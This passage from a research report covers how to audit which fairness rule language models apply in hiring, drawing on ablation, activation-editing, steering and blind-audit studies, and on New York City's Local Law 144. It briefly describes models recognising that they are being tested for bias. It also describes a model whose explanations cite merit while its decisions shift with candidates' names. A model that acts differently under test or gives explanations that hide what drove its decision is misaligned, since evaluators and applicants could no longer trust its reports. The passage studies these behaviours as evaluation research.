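Ablating the matching set lowered the score by 14.2 points on the first kind of question and 20.4 on the second, while ablating random neurons lowered it by 1.4 and 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues also express the drops for the matching set as 17.11 and 34.89 per cent of the score with the correct label. On both kinds of question, ablating the matching set lowered the score about half as much as swapping the label did.

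These neurons do affect the answers, but they may respond to the injected word rather than a principle. For each question, Zhang and colleagues picked the neurons that responded to the label, then ablated them in a prompt that contained the same label. Ablation may just weaken the label's influence. It would be better to pick the neurons using half of the questions, then ablate them on the other half with differently worded labels or none.

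The neurons might also track the option letter. In every example printed in the paper, the equal-treatment answer is (c), while the right answer to the other questions is sometimes (a) and sometimes (b). A neuron that only makes the model more likely to print "c" could therefore be mistaken for a formal-equality neuron. Shuffling the options would test this. Ablating each set of neurons on the questions where its principle is wrong would also help. If the formal-equality set encodes that principle, ablating it on those questions should make the model more likely to treat groups differently.

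The formal-equality set was more compact in all seven models. Across 2,000 questions, it contained 11 per cent fewer neurons on average (about 40,500, against 45,700), and its patterns of use varied along 14 per cent fewer dimensions. Pairs of its neurons also appeared on the same questions more often. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with formal equality being an easy shortcut. It could also simply reflect the answer format, because treating both groups alike is always the same answer, whereas treating them differently can mean favouring either group.

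To find each model's default, they removed the label and compared the total activation of the two sets on each question. In six of the seven models, the formal-equality set was more active on over 70 per cent of questions, including 1,963 of 2,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 2 9B was the exception, with 707 of 2,000.

The models' answers don't fit this lean, at least on affirmative action. The paper's accuracy figures imply that, where equal treatment was right, Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer by default only 40 per cent of the time and Llama 3 8B only 27 per cent. When the researchers asked which principle applied, the seven models answered "difference" for at least 97.6 per cent of the affirmative action questions, although it was right for half. One set of neurons may generally have higher activations than the other, in which case a larger total doesn't mean the model favours that principle.

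Correct labels did not always improve decisions either. In two of the four scenarios, correct and opposite labels produced similar results. When questions about harmful assumptions called for a distinction between groups, Qwen3 8B chose the right group 59 per cent of the time with the correct label and 69 per cent with the wrong one. The ablations covered only affirmative action, where the label matters.

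Even a cleaner result would leave most of the candidate rules untested. Formal equality is not a statistical group criterion, and these questions involve no pool of applicants, so there are no selection rates or error rates to equalize. The neuron tests also omitted the study's three largest models, because GPT-5.6 Luna's weights are not public and the other two were too big for the researchers' hardware.

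### Editing out race and gender

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) combined a matched-pair test with a direct edit of the activations. They gave models real CVs for IT jobs, with names that signalled race and gender, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt. With bare prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. These additions produced the gaps in favour of Black and female candidates mentioned earlier, which reached 12 percentage points in the main results and 15 for particular combinations of model, details and instruction.

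Adding details from Meta's careers page to the prompt raised the race gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also required high selectivity. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

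For the edit, Karvonen and Marks needed a direction in the activations that corresponds to race. At each layer they subtracted the average activations for prompts about Black candidates from those for white candidates, using a separate set of invented scenarios, and rescaled the result. They did the same for gender. The edit then moves the model to a neutral point along each direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

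Here v is the list of activations at one layer and one point in the text, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u. Suppose prompts about white candidates average 6 along the race direction and prompts about Black candidates average 2. The midpoint is 4, so the edit sets every prompt to 4 along that direction and changes nothing at right angles to it.

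In four open models, the edit usually brought the gaps below one point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, greatly reducing the models' preference for graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. This suggests the direction captures something broader than particular names.

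Here, altering the group information changed the decisions, which is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. The unedited models were using group information in these settings, so they were not following formal equality. But the result doesn't show how they used it, because removing it would close the gap whether the model had a flat preference, a separate cut-off for each group or a skewed estimate of merit. The statistical criteria also remain untested, because both groups had the same CVs and so the same base rate.

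The edit also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting by 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Raising everybody to the rate of the most favoured candidates would add about half the race gap plus half the gender gap. In the main results, the largest race gap for any of the four open models was 11 points and gender gaps were generally smaller, so this would probably add no more than about 11 points. The edit probably also made the model less strict. An evaluator who uses such edits as evidence should report the overall acceptance rate before and after.

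Karvonen and Marks describe earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased race-related information from two small models. The erasure removed about half of the bias but generalized poorly to prompts in a different format.

Editing a model's internals can even make its outputs differ more between groups. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, suppressed a gender direction in two Qwen models that recommended books and films. The edit shrank the internal difference between male and female users with identical tastes by up to a factor of eight, but the recommendations those users received diverged more. For Qwen3 32B on films, the difference between the two lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap. A smaller internal difference is therefore not evidence of fairer decisions by itself, and an evaluator needs to measure the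 decisions too.

### A different cut-off or a different estimate of merit

An apparent double standard can come from separate cut-offs or from one cut-off applied to skewed estimates. Editing the race direction can't distinguish between these explanations, because race could be influencing either the estimate or the cut-off.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for the estimate itself. They averaged a model's activations on sentences in which people describe themselves as experts, then subtracted the average for self-described novices to get an "expertise" direction. They then gave three small models a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task and steered the models by adding or subtracting that direction. The table shows the percentage of candidates hired.

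| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 95 | 99 |

Steering clearly changes hiring, but this doesn't show that the models normally decide by expertise. In Llama 3 8B, the candidates it rejected often scored higher on the expertise direction than those it accepted. Steering with directions for adaptability and collaboration also had significant effects, and most of the work-related directions closely resembled one another. The "expertise" direction may instead represent a general impression that a candidate is good.

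Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals behind hiring differ by group even when hiring rates don't. Their appendix doesn't support this, because it reports no significant differences by race or gender in the scores or the hiring rates. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the average expertise score was between 67.0 and 67.3 for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The study gives evaluators a way to look for a skewed estimate of merit, but its hiring results don't show one.

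Models' written reasoning shows some evidence of such a skew. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's decisions about CVs when the candidate was a Black woman and when the candidate was a white man. On average, the kinds of sentence that appeared in the reasoning, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, could explain 77.5 per cent of the effect of race and gender. The result was statistically significant for five of eight CVs. This is consistent with a shifted estimate of merit, but the figure comes from a regression, which can't rule out that the model was already likely to reject the candidate and produced the remark to match.

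Karvonen and Marks found the same ambiguity in individual cases. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a CV with a long record of military IT work under the name Tamika Williams, treating the skills as transferable. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military. They examined 63 CVs on which the model's decision changed with the name, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. An evaluator who read only the explanations would see each decision as a judgement about merit.

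The groups that benefit are another clue to the rule. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and behave acceptably. This training shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, and the representations of race and gender the opposite way. The trained models favoured Black and female candidates but penalised disabled ones. A model that compensated all disadvantaged groups, or equalised their selection rates, would be unlikely to do this.

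An evaluator could separate the two explanations with a further edit, which this report proposes. The evaluator would take matched files for which the model favours group A and record the position of A's copy along the merit direction. They would then run B's copy with its position on that direction set to A's value, changing nothing else. If a ten-point gap falls to two, group membership was acting mainly through the estimate of merit. If the gap stays at ten, the model is probably using a different cut-off for each group. The edit has to cover all the later layers, since the model might otherwise recompute merit from the file. It also needs a merit direction that tracks the model's ordinary decisions, which the expertise direction did not do in Llama 3 8B.

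### Looking for the group criteria

No published study appears to have located a representation that separates demographic parity from equalized odds or calibration. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, for instance, uses equalized odds to score a model's outputs but doesn't test whether the activations represent it. The experiment below is an original design.

The evaluator probes for the quantities a rule needs, because a probe for the name of a criterion could succeed just by detecting words in the prompt. A model that equalizes selection rates needs some estimate of the share of each group selected so far, while one that equalizes true positive rates needs an estimate of the share of qualified people selected in each group. The evaluator can show the model a list of applicants with the decisions already made, then ask for a decision on one more borderline applicant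 from group B.

In most lists the selection rate and the true positive rate would rise and fall together, so the evaluator has to write lists in which only one of them changes. In the earlier shortlist for demographic parity, 50 of group B's 100 applicants were selected, including 27 of the 30 who were qualified. Adding 100 clearly unqualified applicants, all rejected, cuts the selection rate to 25 per cent but leaves the true positive rate at 90 per cent. If the evaluator instead rewrites the files of 24 rejected applicants to make them clearly qualified, the selection rate stays at 50 per cent, but the true positive rate falls to 50 per cent because only 27 of the 54 qualified applicants are selected.

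The experiment then has four steps:

1. Write several hundred lists in which the two rates vary independently.
2. Train one probe for each rate on the activations just before the decision, and test both on lists with different wording and lengths.
3. Edit the activations so that the selection-rate probe reads 25 per cent instead of 50 while the other probe's reading stays the same. Record whether the model becomes more likely to select the borderline applicant. Then do the same for the true positive rate.
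4. Repeat with random edits of the same size, with the answer options in both orders, and with a borderline applicant from group A.

If group A's rates stay fixed, the rules predict the following changes in the borderline applicant's chance of selection.

| Rule | Lower the internal selection rate for B | Lower the internal true positive rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rises | No change |
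| Equal opportunity | No change | Rises |
| Single threshold, formal equality or flat preference | No change | No change |

Equalized odds needs a third probe, for the false positive rate. The base rate must then also vary across the lists, because at a fixed base rate the true and false positive rates together determine the selection rate.

Calibration concerns the model's estimates, so it needs a different test. The evaluator can train a probe on group A's files to read the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant is qualified, then apply the probe to group B's files. If only 45 per cent of the group B applicants with a reading of 60 per cent are qualified, the internal estimate is too high for that group. This assumes that the model represents the chance the same way for both groups. The model might not use the estimate, so the evaluator should also edit it and check whether decisions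 change accordingly.

If neither edit changes the decision, the result is only weak evidence against demographic parity and equal opportunity, because the model might store the rates in a form the probes miss. The changed-pool test needs no access to activations, so it makes sense to run it first. If adding applicants to the pool never alters the decision about a borderline person, the model is probably not tracking any group rate, and the evaluator can skip the search for one and examine the race and gender directions and the estimate of merit.

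## Checking the verdict

An evaluator has to test the audit as well as the model, because the audit's design can produce a pattern that looks like a rule. The question's format, the order of the candidates or a mismatch between the groups' files can create a gap between the groups or hide one.

### Whether the format decides the answer

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether changing the question's format can reverse an audit's result. The format seemed to have this effect in Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid. Models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. If this happened generally, an evaluator could get either verdict by choosing the format.

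Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), mostly about hiring, lending and medical triage. They put each of 12 files per field under 40 names, which signalled four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated files from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked files in sets of four, with ties allowed.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three formats and three fields. None was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing. Without a correction, 36 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive 84 per cent of the time if the models treated every group alike. The researchers' main test was whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations,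 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

The ratings may still slightly favor Black applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.090. The lending gap had a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would have been significant if it were the only test. With 36 tests, a lone significant result needs a p-value of about 0.0014 or lower. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points.

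To show that a gap was small rather than just undetected, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their data ruled out gaps as large as Lukk's, which were a rating advantage of 0.090 points and a ranking penalty of 0.067 places. They ruled out the rating advantage in hiring, lending and triage. They ruled out the ranking penalty only in hiring, where the gap is at most 0.052 places, and only after seeing their first results and collecting 12,000 more rankings of individual files. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

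Even the hiring result is incomplete, because the bound is for Black applicants and Lukk's 0.067 was the penalty for Asian applicants. The study also can't show which fairness criterion any of the models follows, because every group had the same files and therefore the same base rate.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Some of the rankings included the same file under four names, each from a different racial group. The models tied all four files every time. They also tied files that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may show only that the models rank otherwise identical text equally, not that they apply formal equality.

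Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by ranking files of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at every quality level and list position. They also built a placebo version with names from only one group, so any "racial" gap in that version had to come from the design or from chance.

In separate conversations, the models were shown the earlier requests and asked what each was for. The table gives the share of requests that the models described as a test of fairness or bias.

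| Request | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Same file, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same file, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised comparison of races | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo, with no comparison of races | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, and the models chose it for most placebo requests. An evaluator who used only that question would wrongly conclude that the disguise had failed. Even the open question measures only how a model describes a request afterwards, not whether suspicion changed its decision.

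A model may be especially likely to recognize the tests that best separate fairness criteria, because many of them state a different base rate for each group. A prompt saying that 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women are qualified looks like a fairness test. The evaluator can repeat the test with the base rates implied by the applicants' files instead of stated, and see whether the verdict holds. The evaluator can also run a placebo test, for example by replacing men and women with applicants from two training colleges. If the model equalizes selection rates between the colleges as well, its behaviour isn't specific to protected groups.

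### List order and mismatched files

In the disguised rankings, the first file listed gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group gap was 0.049, though the data are too noisy to establish that order mattered more than group. The models in Rozado's side-by-side tests also favoured whoever came first.

Other models favour the candidate who comes last. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four open-weight models two CVs at a time, one stronger than the other. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest CV did best when it came last. A standard correction for order can't work if the effect changes direction between models, so the evaluator should show every pair in both orders and rotate longer lists.

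A mismatch between groups' files is harder to notice. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions to test whether the wording mattered, and Black applicants then appeared to face a penalty of 0.32 standard deviations. But the schedule for assigning names had given the groups different files. Under the original wording, the files that now carried Black names had averaged 2.96 points, and those that now carried white names had averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same files, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 or 0.02.

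An evaluator can catch this error by removing every sign of group membership and having the model score the files again. In a matched-pair test, the groups' averages should then be equal. In a test with different base rates, the averages should differ, but files written to imply the same chance of being qualified should still get similar scores in both groups. In a related check, Kitahara and Yamaguchi removed the explicit labels for race and gender and concluded that the labels were the main cause of the gaps they had measured.

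Random variation can also look like a group effect. Gao and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero and described each decision as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran also set it to zero, but two of the services they used still added randomness. Repeating some requests shows how much the answers vary.

### Scores and shortlist decisions

A November 2026 study by Roy and colleagues shows how far a model's scores can differ from its decisions. For each of 14 Indian jobs, they wrote a CV that met every requirement, then made worse versions by removing required qualifications and better ones by adding preferred qualifications. Each model judged every CV 20 times in each format.

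The middle columns of the table give the share of jobs in which the model's average judgement moved in the right direction after each of three changes. The last two columns give the score cut-off that best reproduced the model's shortlist decisions, and how well it did so, measured as the average of its accuracy on shortlisted CVs and its accuracy on rejected CVs.

| Model | Three requirements removed: decisions / scores | Three preferred qualifications added: decisions / scores | Best cut-off | Match with decisions |
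|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% / 93% | 14% / 100% | 53 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% / 100% | 29% / 100% | 73 | 78% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% / 100% | 0% / 64% | 56 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 73 | 80% |

Many changes to a CV affected the model's score but not its decision. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score was 72 for the original CV, 59.5 for the worst version and 81.2 for the best, but the model shortlisted all three every time. Some of this is unavoidable, since improving a CV that the model always shortlists can't raise its shortlisting rate. An audit of decisions therefore needs files close to the cut-off, or it may find no gap between groups because every file passes.

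An auditor who compares scores can make the opposite mistake. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. Both scores are far above its cut-off of 56, so the difference would probably not change a yes-or-no decision, but it could determine who comes top of a ranked list.

The last column also matters for the single-threshold rule. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, one cut-off on the scores reproduced the decisions rather poorly. These models may use a different cut-off for each job, or may not base their decisions on the scores they state. Either way, if such a model scored both groups alike, an evaluator could not conclude that it shortlisted them alike.

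### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and an employer can often switch this on or off. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) measures how this reasoning affects implicit bias, using a word-association task that covers 15 stereotypes. For example, a model might have to label each word in a list about careers and family either "Ben" or "Julia". It scores 1 if every label follows the stereotype and 0 if the labels are balanced.

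| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce measured bias, because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. The OpenAI comparison used two models, so other differences between them may have contributed. Reasoning had no significant effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as linking "restore" with pleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may draw on social norms that the models learned in training.

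Labelling words is a very different task from shortlisting people. The closest evidence on decisions about people comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who reran the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning on. The advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was an exploratory test in one field. An evaluator should use the same reasoning setting as the employer will, and repeat the audit if that setting changes.

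### Planted rules

An audit may find no gap because its method can't detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this by planting known gaps in the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It recovered gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals around these two estimates included zero. The method worked for large gaps but not reliably for gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

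Recovering the size of a gap doesn't show that an audit can name the rule behind it. For that, the evaluator needs models whose rules are already known:

1. A colleague prepares several copies of a model, each with a different rule. The colleague can put the rule in the prompt or fine-tune the copy, which means training it further on decisions that follow the rule.
2. The colleague checks that each copy follows its rule on new applicants with different base rates.
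3. The evaluator audits every copy without knowing its rule and records a verdict for each.
4. They compare the verdicts with the planted rules.

The second step is necessary because a model may be unable to follow its instructions. In the experiment by Chhikara and colleagues, prompts that named a group criterion lowered accuracy and may not have produced decisions that met it. The set should also include a copy with a flat preference and one that decides inconsistently, because an audit that always names a fairness criterion will be wrong about both.

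Suppose there are five copies for each of seven rules, and the evaluator names the right rule for 28 of the 35, or 80 per cent (95 per cent interval 64 to 90). Guessing would get 14 per cent. The pattern of mistakes is just as useful. If the evaluator reported demographic parity for all five copies that followed it, but also for two that equalized true positive rates, a verdict of demographic parity would be right only five times in seven, assuming every rule was equally likely beforehand. The evaluator should then name both rules when giving that verdict on a real model.

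Copies that follow a rule perfectly make the test too easy. The colleague should also make copies that apply the rule to only a fraction of borderline applicants, to find out how rarely a copy can apply it before the audit misses it.

No published study appears to have run a blind audit of this kind for a language model's fairness criterion. Srivastava et al. and Hiranandani et al. recovered known criteria in simulations, but their simulated choosers were formulas, which wording and list order don't affect.

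### Tracing a criterion to training

Running the same audit at different stages of training can show where a criterion came from. The simplest comparison is between a base model and the version released after post-training, which further trains the model to follow instructions.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared ten such pairs. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. After post-training, the advantages for female and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates was about two and a half times as large. The researchers attribute these increases to post-training.

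But post-training also made the models respond much more to everything else. The weights they gave to qualifications became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, because the base models had almost ignored qualifications. Relative to those weights, the advantages for female and Black candidates grew by only about 10 to 50 per cent, and the disability penalty shrank. The disability penalty still grew in absolute terms, which matters to a disabled applicant. But post-training may have amplified weak tendencies that were already there, so the comparison doesn't show that it created a new principle.

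A base model that chooses almost at random satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, so the evaluator must first check that it can tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Cruz and colleagues found that post-training can change calibration.

The study offers some evidence against one candidate rule, a flat preference for certain groups, which would give them the same advantage whatever the file contained. The post-trained models gave women, Black people and disabled people more credit than others for the same skills, but penalised them more when work experience was missing. The study can't distinguish between the group criteria, because every group had the same range of qualifications.

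Wang and colleagues also examined Olmo 3's public post-training data. In its safety examples, material supporting equality was 34 per cent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent less common than for race. This might explain the disability penalty, but the evidence is only correlational. A stronger test would be to retrain the model with more such material about disability and see whether the penalty falls.

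Fine-tuning could also show which criterion a model adopts when its training leaves the choice open. An evaluator could train the model on the earlier example with equal base rates, where selecting 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from each group of 100 satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. The evaluator would then test the model on whole pools with 60 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. A model that has learned to equalize error rates should select 56 people from group A and 38 from group B, while one that has learned to equalize selection rates should select the same number from each.

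The evaluator should repeat this with several random seeds. If every copy adopts the same criterion, the original model probably already tended toward it. If the copies differ, the random seed determined which criterion each one adopted. A result of 56 and 38 would also fit formal equality, but adding hopeless applicants to the pool, as described earlier, could distinguish the two criteria. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on decisions that fit two fairness criteria and then tested it on cases where they diverge.

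### Wording the verdict

A verdict should list the rules that the results exclude, the rules that remain compatible with them, and the conditions of the test. An auditor is justified in saying that a model "applies" a rule only if the audit has excluded the alternatives. In the table's invented example, applicants' chances of being qualified are spread evenly from 20 to 100 per cent in group A and from 0 to 60 per cent in group B.

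| Part of the verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules excluded | Demographic parity (the model selected 62% of group A and 17% of group B); equal opportunity and equalized odds (true positive rates of 78% and 31%); predictive parity (75% and 55% of those selected were qualified) |
| Rules still compatible | Single threshold and formal equality (the answer switched from no to yes at a 50% chance in both groups) |
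| Task | Deciding whom to interview for a warehouse job |
| Format | One application per prompt, the employer's wording, a yes-or-no answer, reasoning on |
| Model | The exact version and the dates of the test |
| Population | 4,000 invented applicants, half in each group, with base rates of 60% and 30% |
| Reliability | Named the planted rule in 28 of 35 blind tests |
| Not tested | Shortlists made from a whole pool, other jobs, other groups |

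The verdict should include the model version because later models may behave differently. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the race gap differed between older and newer models. The verdict should also include the population, since a result for one population may not hold for another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a bias-detection threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, and recommends setting a new threshold for each deployment.

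### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit. Under this New York City law, employers may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the central figure:

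impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors must calculate this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, auditors replace the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The impact ratio measures how close a tool comes to demographic parity. The rules don't require auditors to find out who was qualified, so a compliant audit doesn't have to report true positive rates, false positive rates, predictive values or calibration. In the earlier worked example, the shortlist that satisfied demographic parity would have an impact ratio of 1, the one for equalized odds 0.68, and the one for predictive parity 0.42. A lottery would also have a ratio of about 1, so the ratio is a poor guide to which fairness criterion a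 tool applies.

The scoring rate can even miss unequal selection. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the above-median scorers in group A score around 90 and those in group B around 60. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only people with scores above 80 will interview nobody from group B. The company Holistic AI raised a similar concern about unusual score distributions in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the rule.

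The audits do have one advantage over tests with invented files, which is that they must normally use records from the tool's real use. Auditors may use test data only when there are too few records, and must explain where it came from. But DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, allows an audit to combine records from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of job. The published summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios, but the rules don't require the prompt or the model version.

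The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, though other discrimination laws still apply. DCWP describes the required calculations as a minimum, so an auditor could add error rates and calibration wherever an employer has records of how well people later did the job.
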